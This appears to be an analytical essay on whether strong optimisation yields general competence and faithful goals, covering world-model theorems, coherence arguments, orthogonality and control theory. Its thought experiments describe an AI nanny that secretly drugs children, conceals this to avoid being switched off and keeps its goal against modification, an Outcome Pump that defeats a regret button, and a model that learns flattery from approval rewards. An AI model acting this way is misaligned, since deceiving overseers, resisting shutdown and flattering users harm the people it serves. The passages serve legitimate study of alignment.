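In the other direction, Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the same variables, without more data. A hospital manager who wants to forecast how many beds the ward will need has a different objective from the doctor's, but could use the same model. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how general competence arises from a narrow training objective, and they cite "Reward is enough" as a source of that idea.

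This is the best mathematical support for the claim that pursuing a fixed objective makes a system generally competent, because the objective really is fixed. But it supports competence over only one set of variables, so a perfect model of the ward would not help the system play chess.

The theorem also assumes an agent that already copes with a very large set of shifts, namely interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would need to know less. They add that a simple reward may not be enough to produce a causal model, because the training data may not contain the necessary information. For example, records might show that a certain fever and infection occur together without showing which causes the other. An agent trained on those records could predict one from the other very well. But however hard anyone optimised it,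 it would have no basis for predicting what would happen after doctors lowered the fever with a drug.

The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's actions don't change the environment. These include diagnosing patients, since calling patients ill doesn't make them ill, labelling images and predicting prices from past data. The proof doesn't cover prescribing a drug, running through a maze, playing chess or most other tasks in reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt think the restriction mainly simplifies the proof and expect that someone can remove it. Until then, the theorem doesn't apply to most of the agents people worry about.

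### Many goals in one environment

Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without any internal representation. Richens and colleagues argue that agents that can achieve many goals do need such a representation. Their theorem allows actions to change the environment but assumes that the environment's rules stay the same.

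The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. *P* is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an approximation of all the values of *P*.

A goal can be to reach certain states, or to take certain actions in them, either immediately, on the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, *n*. Goals can also be alternatives, in which case the agent succeeds by achieving any one of them. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault.

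The agent's policy takes the goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. Its failure rate, *δ*, measures how much less often it succeeds than the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The agent must stay within *δ* on every goal up to depth *n*. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

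To recover *P*, the proof gives the agent an either-or goal. For example, the agent might have to push a stiff door ten times, with a 30% chance of it opening on each push. The agent succeeds if it first presses a green button and the door then opens at most *k* times, or if it first presses a red button and the door then opens more than *k* times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative.

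A good agent presses red when *k* = 2, because the chance of at most two openings is 38%, and green when *k* = 3, because the chance of at most three is 65%. An observer who sees the agent switch to green at *k* = 3 can infer that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten. The observer can do the same for every other action and outcome, without the agent ever stating a probability.

Imperfect agents have some freedom about when to switch. If *δ* = 0.1, the agent may choose the less likely alternative as long as its chance is at least 47%. In the door example, the two chances are never that close, so this agent would still switch at 3. With more pushes, the chances would sometimes be closer, and the agent could switch a little early or late.

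For any failure rate below 1 and any depth above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound at depth 11 is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, which would place the probability between 0.26 and 0.74. At depth 101 the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Greater depth can also make up for a poor success rate. An agent with *δ* = 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, has a bound of about 0.07 if it can do this at depth 1,001.

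For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If *P* is one in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, or five times *P*, so an agent could do well at all these goals without knowing that the event can happen.

Richens and colleagues also state that for small *δ* and large *n* the error shrinks as *δ*/√*n* + 1/*n*. This doesn't follow from the formula above, which shrinks only as 1/√*n* even when *δ* is 0, while the stated rate is then 1/*n*. The two results are compatible because both are upper limits, derived separately. The formula uses Chebyshev's inequality, which relies only on the mean and variance of the number of successes, so the formula holds for any failure rate below 1 but is loose. The faster rate uses the nearly normal distribution of the number of successes in many attempts.

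The faster rate is plausible because a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the mean. Over *m* attempts, the estimate of *P* is therefore off by at most about 1/*m*. The gap between the printed bound and the sharper approximation is small at moderate depths but becomes large as depth increases. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1 at depth 10,001, the bound is about 0.0075 and the approximation is about 0.001.

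### Short-sighted agents

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent whose goals all concern the next step can be optimal without a world model, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the formula.

An agent with a fixed objective only has to know which action is most likely to reach its target. If going left reaches the cheese 60% of the time and going right 40%, it should go left. It should also go left if the figures are 6% and 4%. In the extreme case, every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal and nobody can infer those effects from the agent's choices.

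Planning further ahead makes the size of the probabilities matter. Whether a 60% chance now is better than three attempts at something with a 30% chance depends on the actual numbers, and an agent that knows only their order can't work it out. (The three attempts are better, since at least one succeeds 66% of the time.)

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure had to recover 2,000 transition probabilities, most of them zero because each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and queried them with goals of increasing depth.

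| Steps of experience | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more with well-trained agents, but going beyond depth 100 hardly helped. By that depth, the procedure had probably recovered nearly everything the agent knew, so the remaining error came from the agent itself.

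All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure recovered fairly accurate models anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. But these agents were designed to learn a model of the environment from experience and use it to choose their actions, although the procedure used only the actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

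### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin whenever it faces an either-or goal succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best choice, and we learn nothing from its behaviour. Below that limit, an agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the gap is large enough. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1 at depth 101, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

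Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. Suppose the goal is for the stiff door either to open on the first push or to stay shut for several pushes in a row. The door has a 30% chance of opening on the first push, a 34% chance of staying shut for three pushes, and a 24% chance of staying shut for four. A perfect agent therefore aims to keep the door shut when the goal specifies three pushes, and to open it when the goal specifies four. Those two choices place the probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32. With goals of this type, the error shrinks roughly as log *n*/*n*.

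His most surprising result is that the theorem still holds for agents that can't see what state they are in, even if every state looks exactly the same. In that case an optimal agent only has to get its first move right, which requires knowing which alternative is more likely. After that it can wander at random and achieve the goal without ever noticing, since it has no deadline and will eventually reach every state.

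Cifuentes finds this odd and attributes it to the theorem defining goals in terms of the true states of the world. If goals were defined in terms of what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. He also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick, because wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

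Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines goals for such agents in terms of what they will observe. He agrees that good performance then doesn't generally reveal the hidden workings of the environment, but it does require a kind of memory. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions, and the agent's tasks depend on those predictions, the agent can't do well while treating the histories as the same. For example, a mouse that has just heard a cat should expect something different from a mouse that hasn't, even if both see the same corridor. If the cat doesn't affect the mouse's tasks, the mouse has no reason to remember it.

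### Good performance on average

Nayebi also requires an agent to do well only on average, not at every goal, and allows it to act at random. In his proof, he treats each either-or goal as a bet. If one side wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, choosing the wrong side loses three quarters of the achievable success, a regret of 75%. An agent whose regret on such bets averages 7.5% therefore chooses the wrong side a tenth of the time. When the odds are nearly even, a wrong choice loses almost nothing, so performance on those bets is weak evidence of what the agent knows.

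Average performance is more realistic to measure, but the guarantee is weaker. Only part of Nayebi's error bound shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With an average failure rate of 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.1, however long the goals are. This makes sense because an agent could score well on average while being badly wrong about a small part of its environment.

None of these tests requires an agent to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose two buttons each work half the time, and an agent presses one that fails. The other would have failed too if the buttons always work or fail together, but it would have worked if exactly one button works at a time. The probabilities for each button are the same in both cases, and so is the best policy. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't generally determine what would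 have happened.

### Which results apply to a fixed objective?

Only Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent with a single fixed objective. The later results assume an agent that can take on many goals. They could apply to a fixed objective such as "do whatever the user asks", because each request would then be part of the agent's circumstances. But general competence is already written into that objective, as it is in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

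An agent with only one objective doesn't necessarily need less knowledge. Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to show that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, an alarm might have a button that always turns on a light and a siren together. In an unchanging building, an agent that knows this can plan for any goal without knowing whether the light triggers the siren. But an agent that has to cope with someone removing the bulb does need to know that, even if its only goal is to keep the building quiet.

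How much an agent must know depends on whether it has to cope with changes in its environment. The theorem assumes an agent that keeps achieving its objective under a wide range of changes, which takes a good deal of goal fidelity as well as skill. It then shows that such an agent must have knowledge that would be useful for other objectives. It doesn't show that optimisation will produce such an agent, and a developer who optimises for one goal in one unchanging environment may get an agent that has only memorised a route. Nor does it show that knowledge produces goal fidelity, since the same causal model could help one agent cure patients and another keep them ill.

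An agent may also contain knowledge that it can't use. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. In their environment of 20 states and 5 actions, for example, someone could work out in advance the best first move for each of the roughly 100,000 either-or goals in the proof that involve 50 attempts. A computer could easily store these moves in a table, along with 400 more entries for how to get from any state to any other. An agent that followed the table would be optimal at all those goals, and an observer could use the table to estimate every transition probability to within about 0.02. A planner with those estimates could pursue thousands of other goals in the same environment, but the agent couldn't, because the table has no entries for them.

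## Does strong optimisation remove errors of reasoning?

An agent that reasons badly will usually do worse at any objective, so a process that selects for high scores should tend to weed out bad reasoning. Two arguments build on this. The first is that a strongly optimised agent will have consistent preferences and act as though it were maximising a single quantity. The second is that a powerful system won't misunderstand its own goal, because a system capable of that mistake would make too many others to become powerful. If both arguments worked, a competent system would also be largely faithful to its goal.

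### The cost of inconsistency

Suppose an agent prefers painting A to painting B, B to painting C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to exchange any painting for one it prefers. The agent owns A, and a dealer offers it C for A and 1 unit, then B for C and another unit, and finally A for B and another unit. The agent accepts each offer, which leaves it with its original painting and 3 fewer units. Its preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can repeat these trades until the agent runs out of money.

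A money-pump argument tries to show that an agent with some defect in its preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free (Gustafsson, *Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022). The agent must know in advance what choices it will face, because otherwise its loss might be due to ignorance rather than its preferences.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) extends the idea well beyond circular preferences. In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than if she had not traded. Her mistake was to give 4 apples for each orange and then sell oranges for less. Yudkowsky calls a strategy like hers dominated, because another strategy would have done strictly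 better.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for one child and then can't afford $10,000 of hygiene training that would save about 100 patients. He could have saved about 99 more people for less money. To avoid such losses, he must act as though he put a consistent price on a life, even if he refuses to think of one.

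Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Someone might think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If offered a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, they would value it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They would therefore give a whole apple for it, although they are certain to get only 0.8 back.

Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that avoids all such losses must act like an expected-utility maximiser. In other words, it must act as if it chose whichever action had the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. People often don't. In a version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If *u* is utility in millions of dollars and winning nothing is worth 0, these preferences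 require

$$u(1) > 0.9\,u(5) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45\,u(5) > 0.5\,u(1)$$

Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9*u*(5) > *u*(1), which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A coin toss determines whether a player gets to gamble, and a switch determines which gamble they get. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million with the switch at A, or a 45% chance of $5 million with it at B, so they pay a penny to move it to B. If they win the toss, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

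A player who thinks ahead can avoid paying both pennies, either by leaving the switch alone because they foresee moving it back, or by moving it once and resolving not to touch it again. The preferences in this example violate the independence axiom, which says that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on the chance that neither will take place. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable, and that the agents most content with their own way of deciding may be the ones that violate it.

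Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and leaves the proofs to results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to spot the inconsistencies that remain in a powerful machine, in which case they might as well treat it as consistent. His arguments also don't determine what an agent should want. It can value apples over oranges or the reverse, as long as its trades are consistent with each other.

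### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replies that knowing an agent is perfectly consistent does not help us predict what it will do. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises its expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any policy, including the lookup table that keeps playing the old version of noughts and crosses.

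The agent that trades paintings may not have made an error either. It has wasted 3 units if it cares only about which painting it owns and how much money it has, but not if it enjoys exchanging paintings. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this to people who pay an airline to take them away and bring them home again. They end up poorer, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited them.

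The dispute therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. Expected utility theory allows an outcome to be a state of the world, such as owning painting A, or an entire history, including every trade. If entire histories count, no sequence of trades can prove an agent inconsistent, because each trade happens at a different time and the agent may care about the difference.

Shah's utility functions look like cheating because they only restate the behaviour they are meant to explain. For the twitching robot, the utility function is a record of its twitches. A chess program's behaviour fits a very short function that assigns 1 to a win, 0 to a loss and something in between to a draw. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Simplicity could supply such a connection,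 since an observer can use a short utility function that explains much of an agent's behaviour to predict what the agent will do next. But the theorems don't require the function to be short.

Defenders of the coherence argument can also reply that training would never produce Shah's robot. If a developer scores a delivery robot on how many parcels arrive, one that drives in circles gets a low score, and training changes it. This holds even if the robot prefers driving in circles, because its preferences don't affect the score. That is a good reply, but it relies on the score depending on parcels. If the developer rewarded twitching, equally strong optimisation would produce a robot that twitches very consistently.

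AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reaches a similar position. It accepts that consistency doesn't logically imply goal-directed behaviour but argues that there is still a pressure towards it. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits this pressure to creatures whose choices could thwart their preferences, so an entity without preferences of that kind might not be under this pressure.

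### Agents that can't compare everything

Yudkowsky's case faces another difficulty even if an agent does care about ordinary outcomes. It relies on a theorem that any agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no such theorem exists and that the theorems people cite don't show this.

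The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that an agent's preferences can be represented by expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including independence. It doesn't mention dominated strategies. Theorems about guaranteed betting losses do, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's theorem also mentions dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity means that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.

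Thornley attacks the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this kind of indecision a preferential gap.

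Such a person seems easy to exploit. Suppose they have the egg and a dollar. They might trade both for the album, since they don't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. They might then trade the album for the egg alone, since they don't prefer the album to the egg either. They have lost a dollar and gained nothing.

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The person has given up the egg and the dollar, so they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they never preferred the egg to the album. The policy protects them from every money pump of this type, but no utility function represents their preferences, because the gap is still there.

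The policy requires memory, and it can leave an agent with no permitted option if the agent can't foresee its later choices. Thornley assumes that the agent knows which trades it will be offered, can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the person accepts the album and then unexpectedly has to exchange it for either the egg alone or a cracked egg. Both are worse than the egg and dollar they gave up, so the policy forbids both. If they had foreseen this, they would have kept the egg and the dollar.

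Real agents rarely know all their future trades, so they can't always follow Thornley's policy exactly. But the money pump argument is also weaker against such agents, because their losses may show only that they were ignorant. Another objection is that the policy makes the gap hard for an observer to detect. After the person refuses the egg, an observer might infer that they value the album at least as much as the egg and a dollar. But if they had started with the album and a dollar, the same policy could have made them seem to value the egg more.

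In a discussion of Thornley's essay, a critic offered a short theorem to show that coherence theorems do exist. The critic described an agent by how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and proved that if nobody can pump money out of the agent, its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the proof but objected that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every move.

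The two of them largely agreed on the mathematics in the end and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. For a system with a fixed objective, it is more useful to ask where completeness would come from. A developer who trains a system on a single numerical score has ranked every pair of outcomes that the score covers, and a system that did perfectly on that score would have to respect the ranking. It could still have gaps in its preferences about everything the score leaves out, and training would not affect those gaps unless they affected the score.

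### Which errors does optimisation remove?

Money-pump arguments concern what would happen to an agent in some possible situation, but optimisation responds only to situations that occur. Thornley notes that philosophers outside AI safety generally use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, while writers on AI safety use them to predict what advanced machines will be like. A flaw that would be disastrous if exploited may be irrational, but it can persist indefinitely if nobody exploits it.

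Suppose the agent with the circular preferences meets a dishonest dealer once every thousand days and loses 3 units in one round of trades, an average of 0.003 units a day. A habit of taking the long way to work that wastes 0.5 units every day loses it about 167 times as much, so correcting that habit would improve its score far more. If the agent could avoid the dealer only by making checks that used up 0.01 units a day, its best policy would be to skip the checks and accept the loss every thousand days.

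If other dealers hear about the agent and visit every day, it loses 3 units a day to the same flaw, and the checks are well worth making. Many people in markets, wars and computer security look for mistakes to exploit, so a system that operates there is under much more pressure to be consistent than one that sorts parcels in a warehouse. Training can create this pressure only if the agent meets such dealers before it is deployed. Otherwise, an agent with circular preferences gets the same score as a consistent one, and training does not favour the consistent one.

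Avoiding guaranteed losses doesn't make an agent right about the world, either. Someone might believe that a fair coin has a 99% chance of landing heads and a 1% chance of landing tails. These beliefs are consistent, so no set of bets at those odds guarantees them a loss. They will still lose heavily on average if they bet at those odds often enough, though the mistake costs them nothing if they never bet on coins.

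The coherence argument still supports a weaker claim, that strong optimisation tends to remove an error if the error lowers the score in situations the optimiser encounters, and lowers it by more than avoiding the error would. This can remove many errors, especially in a varied environment with opponents. But it doesn't force an agent to have a single consistent objective covering everything, and inconsistencies that were harmless may become harmful in new conditions.

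The score also determines what counts as an error. Alice's trades were a mistake because she wanted more fruit. If a developer wants happy children but trains a robot to produce smiles, drawing smiles on the children's faces is a mistake from the developer's point of view but a success by the standard the robot was trained on.

### The argument that a powerful system would not misread its goal

Many people find it hard to believe that an intelligent machine would make a mistake like the robot's. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses a machine that tries to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he groups the nanny with two other doomsday machines, the Smiley Tiling Berserker and Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which he calls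 the Gobbling Psychopath.

Loosemore thinks these machines are so incoherent that they are extremely implausible. To overcome the resistance of the entire human race, the nanny must understand a great deal about people, including why they are screaming at it to stop. Yet it treats one conclusion about happiness as beyond question, despite overwhelming evidence that something has gone wrong. A machine that reasoned this way about happiness would presumably do the same about engineering, money and war, and would make too many absurd mistakes to become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

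*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* also suggests that if someone tried to build the nanny, it would probably notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself to become more stable, and probably safer.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains yet cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context and balancing one goal against another, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligence that lacked these abilities.

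Rob Bensinger gave the standard reply in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), which is that understanding what someone meant is different from caring about it. A student may know that a teacher sets essays to help the class learn, and still copy one because they want the grade. The copying isn't evidence that the student has poor comprehension or will do badly at other things. In the same way, the nanny might know exactly what its makers meant by happiness and still have a goal that refers to something else.

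If Bensinger is right, the nanny's makers erred in what they told it to pursue. Its behaviour isn't evidence of a general defect in its reasoning, since it correctly predicts that the drip will produce dopamine and that people will object.

A critic can answer that the distinction is too sharp, at least when the machine has a request to interpret. If a machine tries to work out what a request literally means, it would presumably also take account of the obvious implications. A listener can't simply choose between literal and implied meaning, and people who ask for a cup of tea don't have to add that it shouldn't be stolen. Whether the machine has a request to interpret depends on how its makers gave it the goal.

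### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object more formally to the idea that great intelligence can be combined with a foolish goal. They take the standard case for existential risk from AI to have two premises. The first is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that "intelligence" has a different sense in each premise, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

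The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think that humans would lose control only of a system with general intelligence, which includes the ability to think beyond the current problem. A chess program considers only chess moves. To escape its operators, it would also have to think about passwords, money and people. They think a system able to do that could probably also reflect on its goal. One of them summarised the argument on the LessWrong forum in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* and asked readers to look for anything the pair had missed.

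One possible reply is that instrumental intelligence is enough to make a system dangerous if it is broad. A burglar can consider a much wider range of means, such as bribing the guard or posing as a plumber, without asking himself whether to burgle. Müller and Cannon would say that this widening is what needs explaining. They are right that a chess program won't start bribing people merely because it gets better at chess, but it doesn't follow that anything able to consider new means must also question its ends.

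Another reply is that reflecting on a goal doesn't necessarily change it. To judge one goal worse than another, a system needs some standard, and a planner's standard may be the goal it is examining. People often reject their goals after reflection, but they have many other motives to judge them by, such as affection, pride and fear. A machine with one objective might have nothing comparable. Someone who thinks reason alone can show that certain goals are wrong will disagree, and will also expect a sufficiently rational machine to be motivated by that discovery.

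The last reply weakens the orthogonality premise. A case for serious risk requires only that some superintelligent systems could have harmful goals and keep them, not that every goal can go with every level of intelligence. Müller and Cannon's objection then damages the version of the argument that uses the full premise but leaves a version that uses the weaker one. Defenders of that version have to explain which systems would keep harmful goals and why.

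### A goal built into the scoring of plans

Suppose a nanny plans using two parts. One predicts what each plan will lead to, and the other scores each prediction by the number of smiles in a day. Playing games with the children would produce 60 smiles, and secretly drugging them would produce 100.

At first, the nanny knows little about parents and chooses the drug. It then learns that parents would be horrified, but it still chooses the drug because its score counts only smiles. Later it learns that horrified parents have a 50% chance of switching it off before the drug takes effect. The drug's expected score drops to 50, so the nanny plays games instead. Finally, it learns enough to hide the drug from parents, which cuts the chance of being switched off to 10%. The drug's expected score rises to 90, and the nanny goes back to using it.

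The nanny understood the parents better at each step. For a while, its behaviour even looked as though it had understood what they wanted, but in the end it used its understanding to deceive them. Loosemore's argument fails for this design because the system never interprets its goal, and so can't misread it. The scoring part counts smiles, and better prediction doesn't change that.

The argument also fails if the nanny can modify itself, because its current goal gives it a reason not to change that goal. If it counted only smiles that the parents would approve of, there would be 60 smiles a day instead of 90.

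Yudkowsky's thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* takes this design to an extreme. The Outcome Pump is an imaginary machine that resets time when a future scores badly, so its user tends to end up in one that scores well. The user wants to get their mother out of a burning building. As a safeguard, the machine has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it scores terribly. A burning beam then falls on the user before they can reach the button. The machine understands nothing, so it can't have misunderstood the wish, but it is extremely good at finding futures that score well.

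Loosemore could still object that nobody will reach general intelligence this way. He criticises logic-based machines in particular, and a mind that separates its goal so cleanly from its understanding may be a poor model of anything people will build. That is a reasonable doubt about the design, but it differs from the claim that such a machine would be incoherent.

Designers can also make the score depend on the machine's understanding. If the nanny scored each plan by how much it expected the parents to approve if fully informed, learning more about parents would improve what it aimed for as well as how it planned. But the designers would have to define the score correctly. If they used the parents' reported approval instead, deceiving the parents would again score well.

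### A goal given in words

Suppose someone tells a language-using machine to keep the children happy. Because the machine has no counter for smiles, it has to work out what the instruction means from the words and from what it has learned about children and their parents. It uses the same ability when it reads a recipe or a neighbour's complaint.

Here Loosemore and Pinker have a much stronger case. If the machine thought that a drip was a sensible way to keep children happy, it would probably also respond to "get rid of that stain" by throwing out the carpet. It would constantly fail at ordinary jobs, and its developers would notice. Optimisation is best at removing mistakes this frequent and harmful. A machine that can follow complicated instructions well enough to run a company is unlikely to misunderstand a simple one so badly.

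Developers already give goals in this form. Anthropic's constitution for its language model Claude, quoted in an article by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and asks for genuine care combined with practical wisdom. Nobody could measure these qualities by counting something, so the approach relies on the model's ability to understand what the words mean.

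Müller and Cannon's objection is also stronger here. A machine that has to decide what "happy" means can't treat the goal as fixed and reason only about how to achieve it. It must work out what the parents wanted and whether a given plan would achieve that. This isn't quite the reflection Müller and Cannon have in mind, since the machine might never evaluate whether the parents' aims are good, but better reasoning would at least improve its understanding of the goal.

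The argument shows that such a machine will understand its instructions, but it must also be motivated to follow them. That motive comes from training, and the training score may reward something slightly different from what the instructions ask for. If developers reward a model whenever users like its answers, it may learn that flattering answers score well. Asked for an honest opinion of a bad poem, it could understand the request exactly and still praise the poem, for the same reason that the smile-counting nanny misbehaves.

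Skill with ordinary instructions also does not guarantee a correct reading of unusual ones. People agree about what it means to keep children happy on a wet afternoon, because they have done it many times. They agree much less about what it would mean to keep a whole population happy for a century, and a machine could pass every test of the first task without reaching an acceptable interpretation of the second. For a goal given in words, the argument therefore holds for gross misreadings that would show up in everyday work, provided that training has also made the machine act on what it understands.

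## What do control systems show about holding a goal under disturbance?

A thermostat's goal is a set temperature, not a verbal instruction that it could misread. It measures the temperature and turns the heating up or down to match the setting. This is an example of feedback, in which a system measures how far an outcome is from its target and acts to reduce the difference. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such systems, has exact results on when they hold or lose their targets. Most of these systems can do only one thing, so they are good candidates for showing goal fidelity without general competence.

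### Feedback in a single room

Let *x* be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, so the target is *x* = 0. A heat pump warms or cools the room by *u*. Everything else that affects the temperature, such as sunshine, is the disturbance *d*. With time in hours, the temperature changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + d$$

The −*x* term makes the room drift back to its target if nothing disturbs it. If the sun adds a constant *d* = 10 and the heat pump is off, the room settles 10 degrees above its target, where −*x* and *d* cancel.

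The simplest controller cools in proportion to the error, so *u* = −*Kx*, where the number *K* is the gain. The room then settles at

$$x = \frac{d}{1+K}$$

The error is 1 degree with *K* = 9 and 0.1 degrees with *K* = 99. It is never zero, because at *x* = 0 the heat pump would do nothing and the sun would warm the room again.

An integral term removes this error by making the controller also cool in proportion to a running total of past errors, with a gain of *K*ᵢ. The total grows while the room is too warm and stops growing only when *x* = 0. By then the heat pump is supplying exactly 10 units of cooling, although the controller was never given the strength of the sunshine. The same controller would work if the heat pump were a fifth weaker or the room leaked heat twice as fast, as long as the system stayed stable, meaning that its swings died away.

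Suppose the effect of the sun rises at a steady rate *c*. The cooling has to rise at the same rate, and the running total can produce that rise only if the room stays slightly too warm. The error settles at *c*/*K*ᵢ, which is 0.2 degrees if *c* = 2 and *K*ᵢ = 10. A second integral, which adds up the running total itself, would remove this error, but an error would remain if the disturbance accelerated.

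### The internal model principle

When the error is zero, the controller's input is zero, but it must still cancel the disturbance, so some part of it must be able to generate the cancelling signal unaided. A single integral, which is a stored total, can generate a constant signal, and a double integral can generate a steadily rising one. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

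Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed this idea into the internal model principle in the 1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that exact regulation for a given class of signals is possible only if the controller contains a copy of the exosystem, the process that generates the disturbances and the target's movements. The principle doesn't require the controller to contain a model of the room, though the designer may use knowledge of the room to keep the loop stable. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) explains that the principle is useful in practice because engineers can build in the signal model first and then stabilise the loop as a separate problem.

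This requires much less than the causal model that, by Richens and Everitt's theorem, can be extracted from an agent that copes with every shift. An integral controller's whole model of sunshine is one number that changes only when there is an error. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls integral control the clearest success of regulation theory, and notes that this model is necessary and often sufficient when the environment's signals are constant. Tracking a moving target also requires a model. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves that the controller must contain the generator of the target signal even if there are no disturbances.

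The principle depends on further conditions. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls it a mold for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. He points out that a system whose output is always zero needs no model. The stuck heater in the insulated cellar is a similar case. A common way to exclude such cases is to require that regulation still work after small changes in the system. Suppose the heat pump uses a perfect sunlight meter to set *u* = −*d*. This works without an internal model, but only while the heat pump is exactly as strong as its designer thought. If it is 10% weaker, a tenth of the disturbance remains and the room is 1 degree too warm, an error the integral controller would have removed.

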